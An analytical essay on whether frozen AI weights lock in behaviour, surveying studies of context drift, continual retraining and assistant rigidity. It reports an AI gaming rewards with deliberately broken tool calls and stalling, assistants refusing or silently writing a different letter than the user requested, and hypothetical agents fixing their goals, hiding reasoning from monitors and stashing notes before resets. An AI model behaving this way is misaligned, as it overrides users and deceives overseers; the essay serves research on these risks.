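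It is unclear whether anyone has found a way for AI systems to keep learning without forgetting what they learned before. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* (2026) reports that in March 2026 researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik were still arguing that AI systems stop learning once deployed and need teams of engineers to retrain them. Google has built a prototype called Hope, in which some parts change quickly, others slowly, and the deepest layers hardly at all. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that this design does not solve forgetting. He adds that companies rely on static weights to build trust: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

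At least one commercial product has come close to CodeBot, however. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, described its method in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, an online course. SpaceX bought the company that August, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build in November. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain, the company:

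1. collects billions of tokens from people using its coding model, Composer;
2. turns their reactions into rewards;
3. adjusts all the model's weights to earn more reward;
4. tests the result for signs that it has become worse;
5. releases the new version if it passes.

The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison test with real users, the method raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. The gains are modest, but a competing company might not want to give them up.

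Each version of Composer passes the company's tests before release and then stays frozen until the next one replaces it, so the model doesn't change with every click. A new version every five hours would still mean about 1,750 versions a year, far more than an outside evaluator could examine closely.

Composer also learned two unwanted habits. The company discarded examples in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a deliberately broken tool request when it expected to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking users questions, since it got no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught the second habit because the rate of editing fell sharply, and they changed the rewards to stop both.

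A slower change would be harder to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each update lowers that rate by 0.01 percentage points. A test that compares each version with the previous one would almost certainly miss the change, but after a year of updates every five hours, the model would refuse only about 81.5%. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the change, which is a good reason to keep the original weights even if nobody plans to use them again.

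### Histories that make assistants more rigid

In most of the experiments so far, a long context pushed a model away from its earlier answers or its assigned goal. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied the opposite problem, in which an assistant gives so much weight to what a user used to want that it resists what the user wants now.

Yang first collected 118 public reports from users of AI products. In one, a user asked for a final image prompt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and refused to help.

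To test the pattern, Yang had six models advise a simulated executive who had removed a senior engineer named Alex. Each conversation lasted ten rounds, in which the executive either insisted that the removal was right, expressed doubts but kept returning to that view, or came to regret it. The executive then reversed position without giving a reason. After the first two kinds of conversation, the executive asked for a letter offering Alex the job back. After the third, the executive asked for an announcement that the company would hire someone else.

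Each model had 15 runs of each kind. In a second test, a founder talked through the risks of taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board about the decision.

| Model | Wrote the document about Alex (of 45) | Made unrequested changes (of those written) | Board email: as asked / different decision / withheld (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
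| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the email) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

The history affected whether the models complied. When five of them received the requests about Alex in a new conversation, they wrote the document all 130 times. The models that complied after a long history could still use it. When the executive later asked for their opinion, 268 of 270 responses took a position based on the earlier conversation. The models differed in whether they acted on that position without being asked.

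Some of this resistance may have been sensible. A human assistant might also ask questions if an executive spent an hour condemning a former employee and then offered him his job back. In 38 of the 41 cases where Claude failed to deliver, it asked for an explanation or urged the executive to reconsider, and did not refuse outright. Yang did not test what happens when the user explains the change. It is harder to defend emailing the board that the company was only pausing its plans when the founder had decided to drop them.

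The most revealing result for lock-in is that Claude was reluctant to bring Alex back after a history hostile to him, but also reluctant to shut him out after a sympathetic one. The same weights produced opposite positions, depending on the conversation. Accumulated context can make behavior very stable, but that behavior may have little to do with the values that training put in the weights. Kimi and GLM mostly resisted rehiring Alex, which suggests that they combined the history with a leaning of their own.

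### Resistance that users may not notice

When a model openly refuses a request, the user at least knows it. Yang tested what happens when a model quietly writes something other than what the user requested, in an experiment with 360 people in the United States. Participants imagined investing $10,000 in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. In the scenario, the lead investor then pulled out money, and the participants decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted all the assistant's replies.

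When the assistant simply complied, 88.3% of participants sent the cancellation. When it questioned the decision, resisted or asked permission to give its view, between 46.8% and 60.7% did. In another group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change. Of these participants, 86.7% sent a letter, but only 11.7% sent one that cancelled the investment. They rated the assistant as no more inclined to question them than participants whose assistant had complied did.

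Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterward that they still wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend, but Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so it is unclear whether they changed their minds before or after sending it. Even with a compliant assistant, 43.3% of participants ended up preferring suspension. Participants could request changes to the letter but could not edit it themselves.

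An institution could face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a parliament lowers the voting age and asks an AI that has administered the old rule for decades to draft the new regulations. The parliament can overrule the AI if it refuses. But if the AI writes regulations that delay the change indefinitely, the members may pass them, believing they have carried out their decision.

An assistant's rigidity is not always a fault. In one of the public reports, a programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. A constitution works in much the same way, since people adopt it partly to restrain their own later decisions. Unlike the programmer, however, citizens born a thousand years after the founders would not have chosen the restrictions themselves.

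Yang calls the pattern "relational schema lock-in", but it occurs within a single conversation and disappears when the user starts a new one. The study did not test memory that carries over between sessions. If stored notes have the same effect, the resistance could last for as long as the assistant keeps them.

### An agent that reasons about its own goals

A system with memory might also change its goals without any outside influence. In 2025 an AI safety researcher described how this could happen to a future language-model agent that starts out helpful and ethical, works on long projects, and remembers some of its conclusions.

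Developers would train such an agent to think carefully about its subgoals, because an agent that misunderstands one wastes its effort. The agent could apply the same reasoning to the goal its user gave it. If it asks why it is following that goal, it will find that the reason is its training, and that nobody knows exactly what goals the training produced. Working out what those goals are could seem useful to the agent, since misunderstanding them would make it less likely to achieve them.

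An agent that keeps memories might imagine situations far from its training, such as what it would do if it ran the world. In those situations, its values could lead it to conclusions that its developers never intended. If it records such a conclusion in memory, a single line of thought could influence everything it does afterward.

The agent might also try to make the conclusion permanent. An agent with several goals has to decide which matters most, and because its later self could undo that decision, it has a reason to protect its priorities against change. The researcher compares this to a liquid becoming solid and once hoped it would stabilize good goals, but now thinks that less likely because an agent about to fix its goals would have a reason to reexamine them first. The agent could lock in its goals without its makers having decided that it should.

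Developers could train agents not to question their main goals, or they could monitor the agents' reasoning. The researcher expects both methods to help for a while but doubts they would work indefinitely. It is difficult to train an agent to think hard about everything except itself, and a capable agent might learn to hide its reasoning from a monitor.

In the discussion that followed, one reader replied that thinking about a goal is different from changing it. People can understand why they get thirsty and even wish they didn't, but they can't decide to stop. Developers have put so much computation into making models follow instructions that this tendency may be just as hard to reason away. The researcher answered that hunger strikers reason their way to a goal that overrides a basic drive. They still feel hungry, but they act on the new goal.

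The thirst comparison is strongest for a frozen model, because reasoning can't change its weights. But a stored note about its "real" goals would still affect its behavior. The agent could keep its tendency to follow instructions but change its view of whose instructions count.

Another reader expected alignment to keep looking much as it does now, with better typical behavior and more alarming exceptions, partly because memory can't easily override what a model learned in training. A third suggested that an agent might come across a purpose that seemed right as its context changed, and stick to it without deliberating. This reader thought the size of the risk would depend on how developers implement memory, especially on how far it lets a system move from its original state.

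There is little direct evidence either way. By September 2025 the researcher had found no experiment on what happens when models reason at length about their goals. Some users had reported that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive, but it did so in conversations about its nature and may have been playing a role. In one long conversation, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals, but the researcher had guided it with leading questions, so this shows only that the model could produce the idea.

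Resets would make the danger much smaller. Suppose a thousand agents each have a 1% chance per year of reaching an unwelcome conclusion about their goals and storing it. If they keep their notes for a century and never reverse such a conclusion, about 634 will hold one by the end. If the institution erases their notes every year, only about 10 will hold one just before each reset. Erasing the notes doesn't remove the tendency, since an agent running on the same weights could reach the same conclusion again. An agent that wanted to protect its new goals would also have a reason to hide a copy of its notes before the next reset.

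## When fixed weights would produce fixed behavior

Erasing an agent's notes resets it because the notes hold everything it has learned since its last reset. The other shifts in behavior that researchers have measured in models with frozen weights are similar. The weights did not change, so the cause was in the context, and changing the context is often the simplest remedy.

### The experiments side by side

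| Study | What stayed fixed | What varied | How far behavior moved | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues, debate | Weights and questions | Ten rounds of argument | GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions | A new conversation |
| Geng and colleagues, reading | Weights and questions | Up to 80,000 words of political text | Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions and 23.3% of its actions | A new conversation |
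| Lampinen and colleagues | Weights and questions | A replayed conversation about chakras | Gemma's internal margin between true and false answers turned negative for chakra questions, but held roughly steady for general facts | A new conversation |
| Arike and colleagues | Weights and a briefly stated goal | Messages favoring the opposite goal | Drift of 0.25 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 | A more forceful statement of the goal |
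| Menon and colleagues | Weights and a forcefully stated goal | Another model's record of drifting | Several newer models drifted too; only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered | Removing the record |
| Lu and colleagues | Weights | The subject of conversation | Little movement away from the Assistant in coding, much more in therapy-like talks and discussions of AI | An ordinary task, in some cases, or activation capping |

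These studies use different scales, so the table can't show which shift was largest. Emptying the context is a more reliable remedy than a forceful prompt. Geng and colleagues define a belief shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, c is the accumulated text and ∅ is an empty context, so emptying the context restores the original probabilities by definition. A forceful prompt stopped drift under steady pressure but not after a long detour.

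An operator also has to notice that a model needs restoring. Arike and colleagues asked each trading agent to state its goal at the end of the hardest runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had drifted least, never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini, which had drifted most, did so in a large majority of runs. But the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested often identified the right goal and still kept the wrong stocks. Asking an agent to state its goal can therefore reveal some drift but can't rule it out.

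### A condition both sides can accept

The lock-in argument and the reply can both be right if the system's behavior varies only within limits. Let C be the set of contexts that will actually reach the system. For each context c, let V(c) be the set of outputs that count as acting on the original values. Fixed weights then produce fixed values if

P_θ(y is in V(c) | c) ≥ 1 − ε for every c in C

where ε is an error rate that the institution can survive.

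V depends on the context because the same values can require different actions when the facts differ. In the election example, the model approves the suspension with probability 0.30 after reading forty extra pages. If those pages are a script for a video blog, V contains only refusal, so 0.30 is far too high. But if they report a flood, and the founders wanted as many citizens as possible to vote, V contains approval of a two-week delay, so 0.30 is far too low.

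Freezing the weights fixes the probabilities in this condition but not C or V. Events and other people largely determine C, and somebody has to judge what belongs in V. The lock-in argument therefore needs more than exact copying. But the reply doesn't show that the condition must fail, because a jailbreak that nobody ever sends to the system lies outside C. In Ines's case, the founders had never decided whether 400 copies of one woman were 400 voters, so the judge had no V to stay within.

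An institution could try to test whether the condition holds. If it draws n contexts at random from those the system will meet and finds no violations, it can be 95% confident that the average violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests with no violations, which may be feasible for software. Drawing a random sample is difficult, though, because the petitions the system will receive next century don't exist yet.

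Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* describes inputs that testers can't produce. Suppose an AI secretly plans to misbehave only when it sees the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. It can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't stage the situation unless they can find the factors. Very long histories are also hard to test, because simulating decades of work takes a lot of resources. The paper proposes supervising the system whenever it meets an input recognizably unlike anything in the tests.

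### Making the model less sensitive to context

One way to meet the condition is to choose or train a model whose choices depend less on context, or to constrain its activations as it runs. Ideally, the model would respond only to relevant facts. If r(c) stands for the facts in c that bear on the decision, then

P_θ(y | c) = P_θ(y | r(c))

Two petitions reporting the same flood would then have the same chance of approval, however their authors had worded them.

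A model that ignores nearly everything it reads is easier to make. If a model approved 1% of suspensions whatever it read, it would handle the video script well but refuse almost every justified delay after a flood. Current models give some reason to worry about this trade-off. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their political answers less after reading than most of the other models did, and Geng and colleagues attribute this to a limited ability to learn from long contexts. A judge with that limitation would be hard to mislead with a long document because it would learn little from any long document, including an accurate one.

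Clearer instructions are an easier remedy for drift. Menon and colleagues compared two versions of the fund manager's prompt, identical except that one explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. With that requirement, GPT-5 mini consistently recovered after taking over from a drifted agent, whereas its recovery had been imperfect without it. Most other models improved slightly or not at all, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did marginally worse. Founders can therefore remove some drift by writing more carefully, but only where they foresee the ambiguity.

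Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing Gemma's activations in a given direction could have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation. In their opposite-day experiment, a direction that had separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed. The prompt was artificial, but a correction that engineers had calibrated on an AI judge at the start of a hearing might also push it the wrong way later on.

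Preventing drift would also carry a risk. Menon and colleagues point out that a model's inability to hold a goal over a long context currently limits how much harm a deceptive model can do. A model that resists drift may also resist correction. A context-sensitive judge might at least respond to an argument that it was mistaken if the founders had trained the wrong values into it.

### Controlling what reaches the model

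An institution can instead leave the model as it is and restrict its input. Lu and colleagues found that well-defined tasks, technical questions, requests to edit a draft, and practical how-to questions reliably kept models near the Assistant. A court could apply this finding by giving its judge a standard form with the facts of the case and excluding personal appeals and questions about the judge's nature.

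The drawback is that the judge can consider only what the form covers. A form written before anyone had copied a human mind would have no box for the thirty years the 400 women spent living apart. Someone would have to add one, and its wording could influence the ruling.

Restrictions might have to extend beyond the court. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider it possible, though unlikely, that some AI systems would be stable only if they never encountered certain ideas. The institution might then need enough surveillance to stop people from inventing or spreading those ideas. The experiments on reading suggest that there could be many such ideas for a model like Grok 4, since ordinary works of political philosophy changed its answers. Filtering the judge's briefings would be much easier than censoring a civilization, but it would get harder as more petitions contained the ideas.

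Short, controlled contexts also let someone misuse the model by dividing up a task. Suppose an official wants to suspend an election. He asks one copy of the model to schedule repairs at polling stations, another to reassign election staff, and a third to draft a notice that voting will resume when the stations reopen. Each request looks harmless, and each answer may fall within V for the context that copy receives, but together the answers stop the election. To prevent this, some part of the system has to receive all the requests, which gives that part a long context again.

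### Combining many copies

A third option is to give the same case to many copies of the judge and adopt the majority's ruling. Suppose that each of 11 copies errs with probability 5%, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least six copies err. Writing C(11, k) for the number of ways to choose k copies out of 11, the probability of that is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.000006, for k from 6 to 11

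That is about 6 errors in a million cases, compared with 50,000 in a million for a single judge.

The extra computing may be cheap. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimated that chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or perhaps more, rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, 11 judges that each used that much computing power would cost about $110 an hour.

Now suppose that all 11 read the same document, and that 1% of the time it misleads every one of them. The error rate becomes

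0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.010006

One judge in this situation would err about 6% of the time, so the vote still helps. But even a thousand judges would not get the error rate below about 1%, because extra copies remove only the independent errors.

Exact copies are especially likely to err together. If they read the same context, they all have the same probability of error, and only the random choice of tokens makes their answers differ. An average error rate of 5% could mean that each copy has a 5% chance of error in every context, in which case voting reduces the rate to 6 in a million. It could also mean that every copy is certain to err in one context out of 20 and never errs in the others, in which case voting leaves the rate at 5%. An institution that knows only the average can't tell which is true.

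Voting also amplifies any tendency the copies share. When each copy approves the suspension with probability 0.30, a majority of 11 copies approves it about 8% of the time. If a more persuasive document raises each copy's probability to 0.70, the majority approves about 92% of the time. The institution would then be better off asking a single copy, which would approve 70% of the time.

Giving each copy a different briefing can make shared errors rarer. If each of the 11 copies read its own document, and each document had an independent 1% chance of misleading its reader, the majority would err about 16 times in a million. In practice, the documents would all describe the same case and might repeat the same false report. The copies would also share any flaw in their weights. The institution could use several models with different weights, but it would have to align each one and decide what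 to do when they disagreed.

### Behavior that varies within limits

Lock-in requires only that the set of likely long-run outcomes shrink, so a system can cause it without always acting the same way. Suppose a society could adopt any of a thousand combinations of tax and voting rules, but its AI judge accepts only 50. The combination in force may change every few years, depending on who briefs the judge. Nobody could predict the tax rate a century ahead, but the other 950 combinations would be excluded for as long as the judge kept its position.

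Variation in a model's answers therefore refutes lock-in only if it changes something the lock-in was meant to preserve. When Trhlik and colleagues changed the writing task, models traded one good against another at quite different rates but still ranked outcomes in broadly the same order. Founders who wanted only a lasting ban on certain weapons could tolerate much more variation than founders who wanted every clause of a long constitution to keep its meaning.

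As with frequent retraining, the institution has to compare each ruling with the original values, not just with the previous ruling, or small departures could add up unnoticed.

### Whoever writes the context

When context steers an AI's behavior, whoever writes the context shares lasting control over it. In *The importance of AI character*, a paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) define character as a set of stable dispositions that shape, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations. In their sense, an AI's character depends on its weights and on surrounding software, such as the system prompt and the classifiers that restrict its outputs. Several AIs that work together as one entity can have a single character.

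On this definition, freezing an AI's weights does not freeze its character unless the institution also fixes the standing instructions and the filters, or controls who may change them. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that many users will be able to override an AI's character by jailbreaking it, dividing up tasks, rewriting the system prompt or training the model further. Freezing the weights prevents only the further training.

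MacAskill and Davidson imagine a treaty under which two rival countries' AIs follow a jointly negotiated constitution. This would reassure the weaker country that the stronger one won't use AI to depose its leaders. Inspectors could confirm that both countries run the agreed weights by comparing files. But if one country secretly added instructions telling its AI that the other had already broken the treaty, the weights would still match. The inspectors would also have to check the prompts, filters and stored notes, and perhaps the reports that the AI reads.

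The weights still limit what a writer can achieve. An official who can choose between contexts A and B can raise the chance of approval from 1% to 30%, but he needs a more effective text to raise it further. Earlier experiments also showed that prompts often change a model's answers, but not in the intended direction.

An official who controls how often the model receives a request has more power. If he can submit the request seven times in context B and use any approval he gets, he has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.7⁷) of getting at least one. In context A, seven attempts would give him only about a 7% chance. Rules about who may petition the judge, how often, and with what documents may therefore matter as much as the judge's training.

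Whoever trains the model keeps some influence too, especially over how it behaves in rare events. MacAskill and Davidson expect competition and human instructions to constrain AI character but not fully determine it. Constitutional crises are so uncommon that market pressure does little to shape how an AI behaves in one. Its response could depend heavily on dispositions its developers chose years earlier, together with what the people in charge tell it that day.

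### Do inconsistent agents become consistent?

The need to manage context might shrink if AI systems tend to become more consistent. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that inconsistent agents face some pressure to change. In one of her examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes.

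The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had objected that any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function, so the assistant might simply like that sequence of purchases. Grace replies that we should look at what the assistant actually prefers. If it wants its user to have more money and a better membership, but weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. It then has a reason to reform itself, its makers have a reason to fix it, and agents that waste less have a competitive advantage.

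Context-dependent values may avoid part of this pressure. Grace describes a creature that would trade 15 blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays, but only 10 on other days. If it really cares about Tuesdays, it isn't inconsistent and has no obvious reason of its own to change. But an owner who wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball on any day has a reason to retrain an assistant that pays $15 because it is Tuesday.

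Grace does not claim to know how strong these pressures are. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, but engineers can redesign software much faster than evolution redesigned people.

Other writers doubt that intelligent systems naturally develop a single fixed goal. They think of values as influences on decisions whose strength depends on the situation. Natural selection favored reproduction, but mammals ended up with several drives, including fear, play and friendship, which they seem to care about for their own sake. An agent with several drives might not want to replace them with one formula, because it could lose things it cares about.

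Critics of this view reply that a capable agent would notice its conflicting impulses and organize them to get more of what it wants. They add that it might also build a more consistent successor while leaving itself unchanged. Defenders of the view answer that the first argument assumes such an agent would want consistency. Neither side has shown how strong these tendencies would be in advanced AI.

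If Grace is right, context dependence should decline over successive generations of AI, fastest where it wastes resources or annoys the people who can retrain the system. It could last where a system's values really depend on context and nobody minds. If the other writers are right, context dependence will remain a normal feature of intelligent systems, and a lasting institution will have to keep managing what its AIs read indefinitely.

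Results so far are mixed. The newer trading agents resisted direct pressure that had changed GPT-4o mini's behavior, as one might expect given pressure from developers. But many of them inherited drift from another agent's record. In the study by Trhlik and colleagues, the most capable model changed its preferences between writing tasks more often than the smallest one.

A permanent freeze would weaken all three pressures that Grace describes. An agent can't revise weights that its owners refuse to change, and its makers no longer retrain it. If the institution also dominates the world, a more consistent rival can't displace it. Any inconsistency in the judge at the time of the freeze would then last as long as its values. A judge with a memory could write itself a rule for resolving the inconsistency, but that rule would be part of its context, so the next reset would erase it unless the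 institution chose to keep it.
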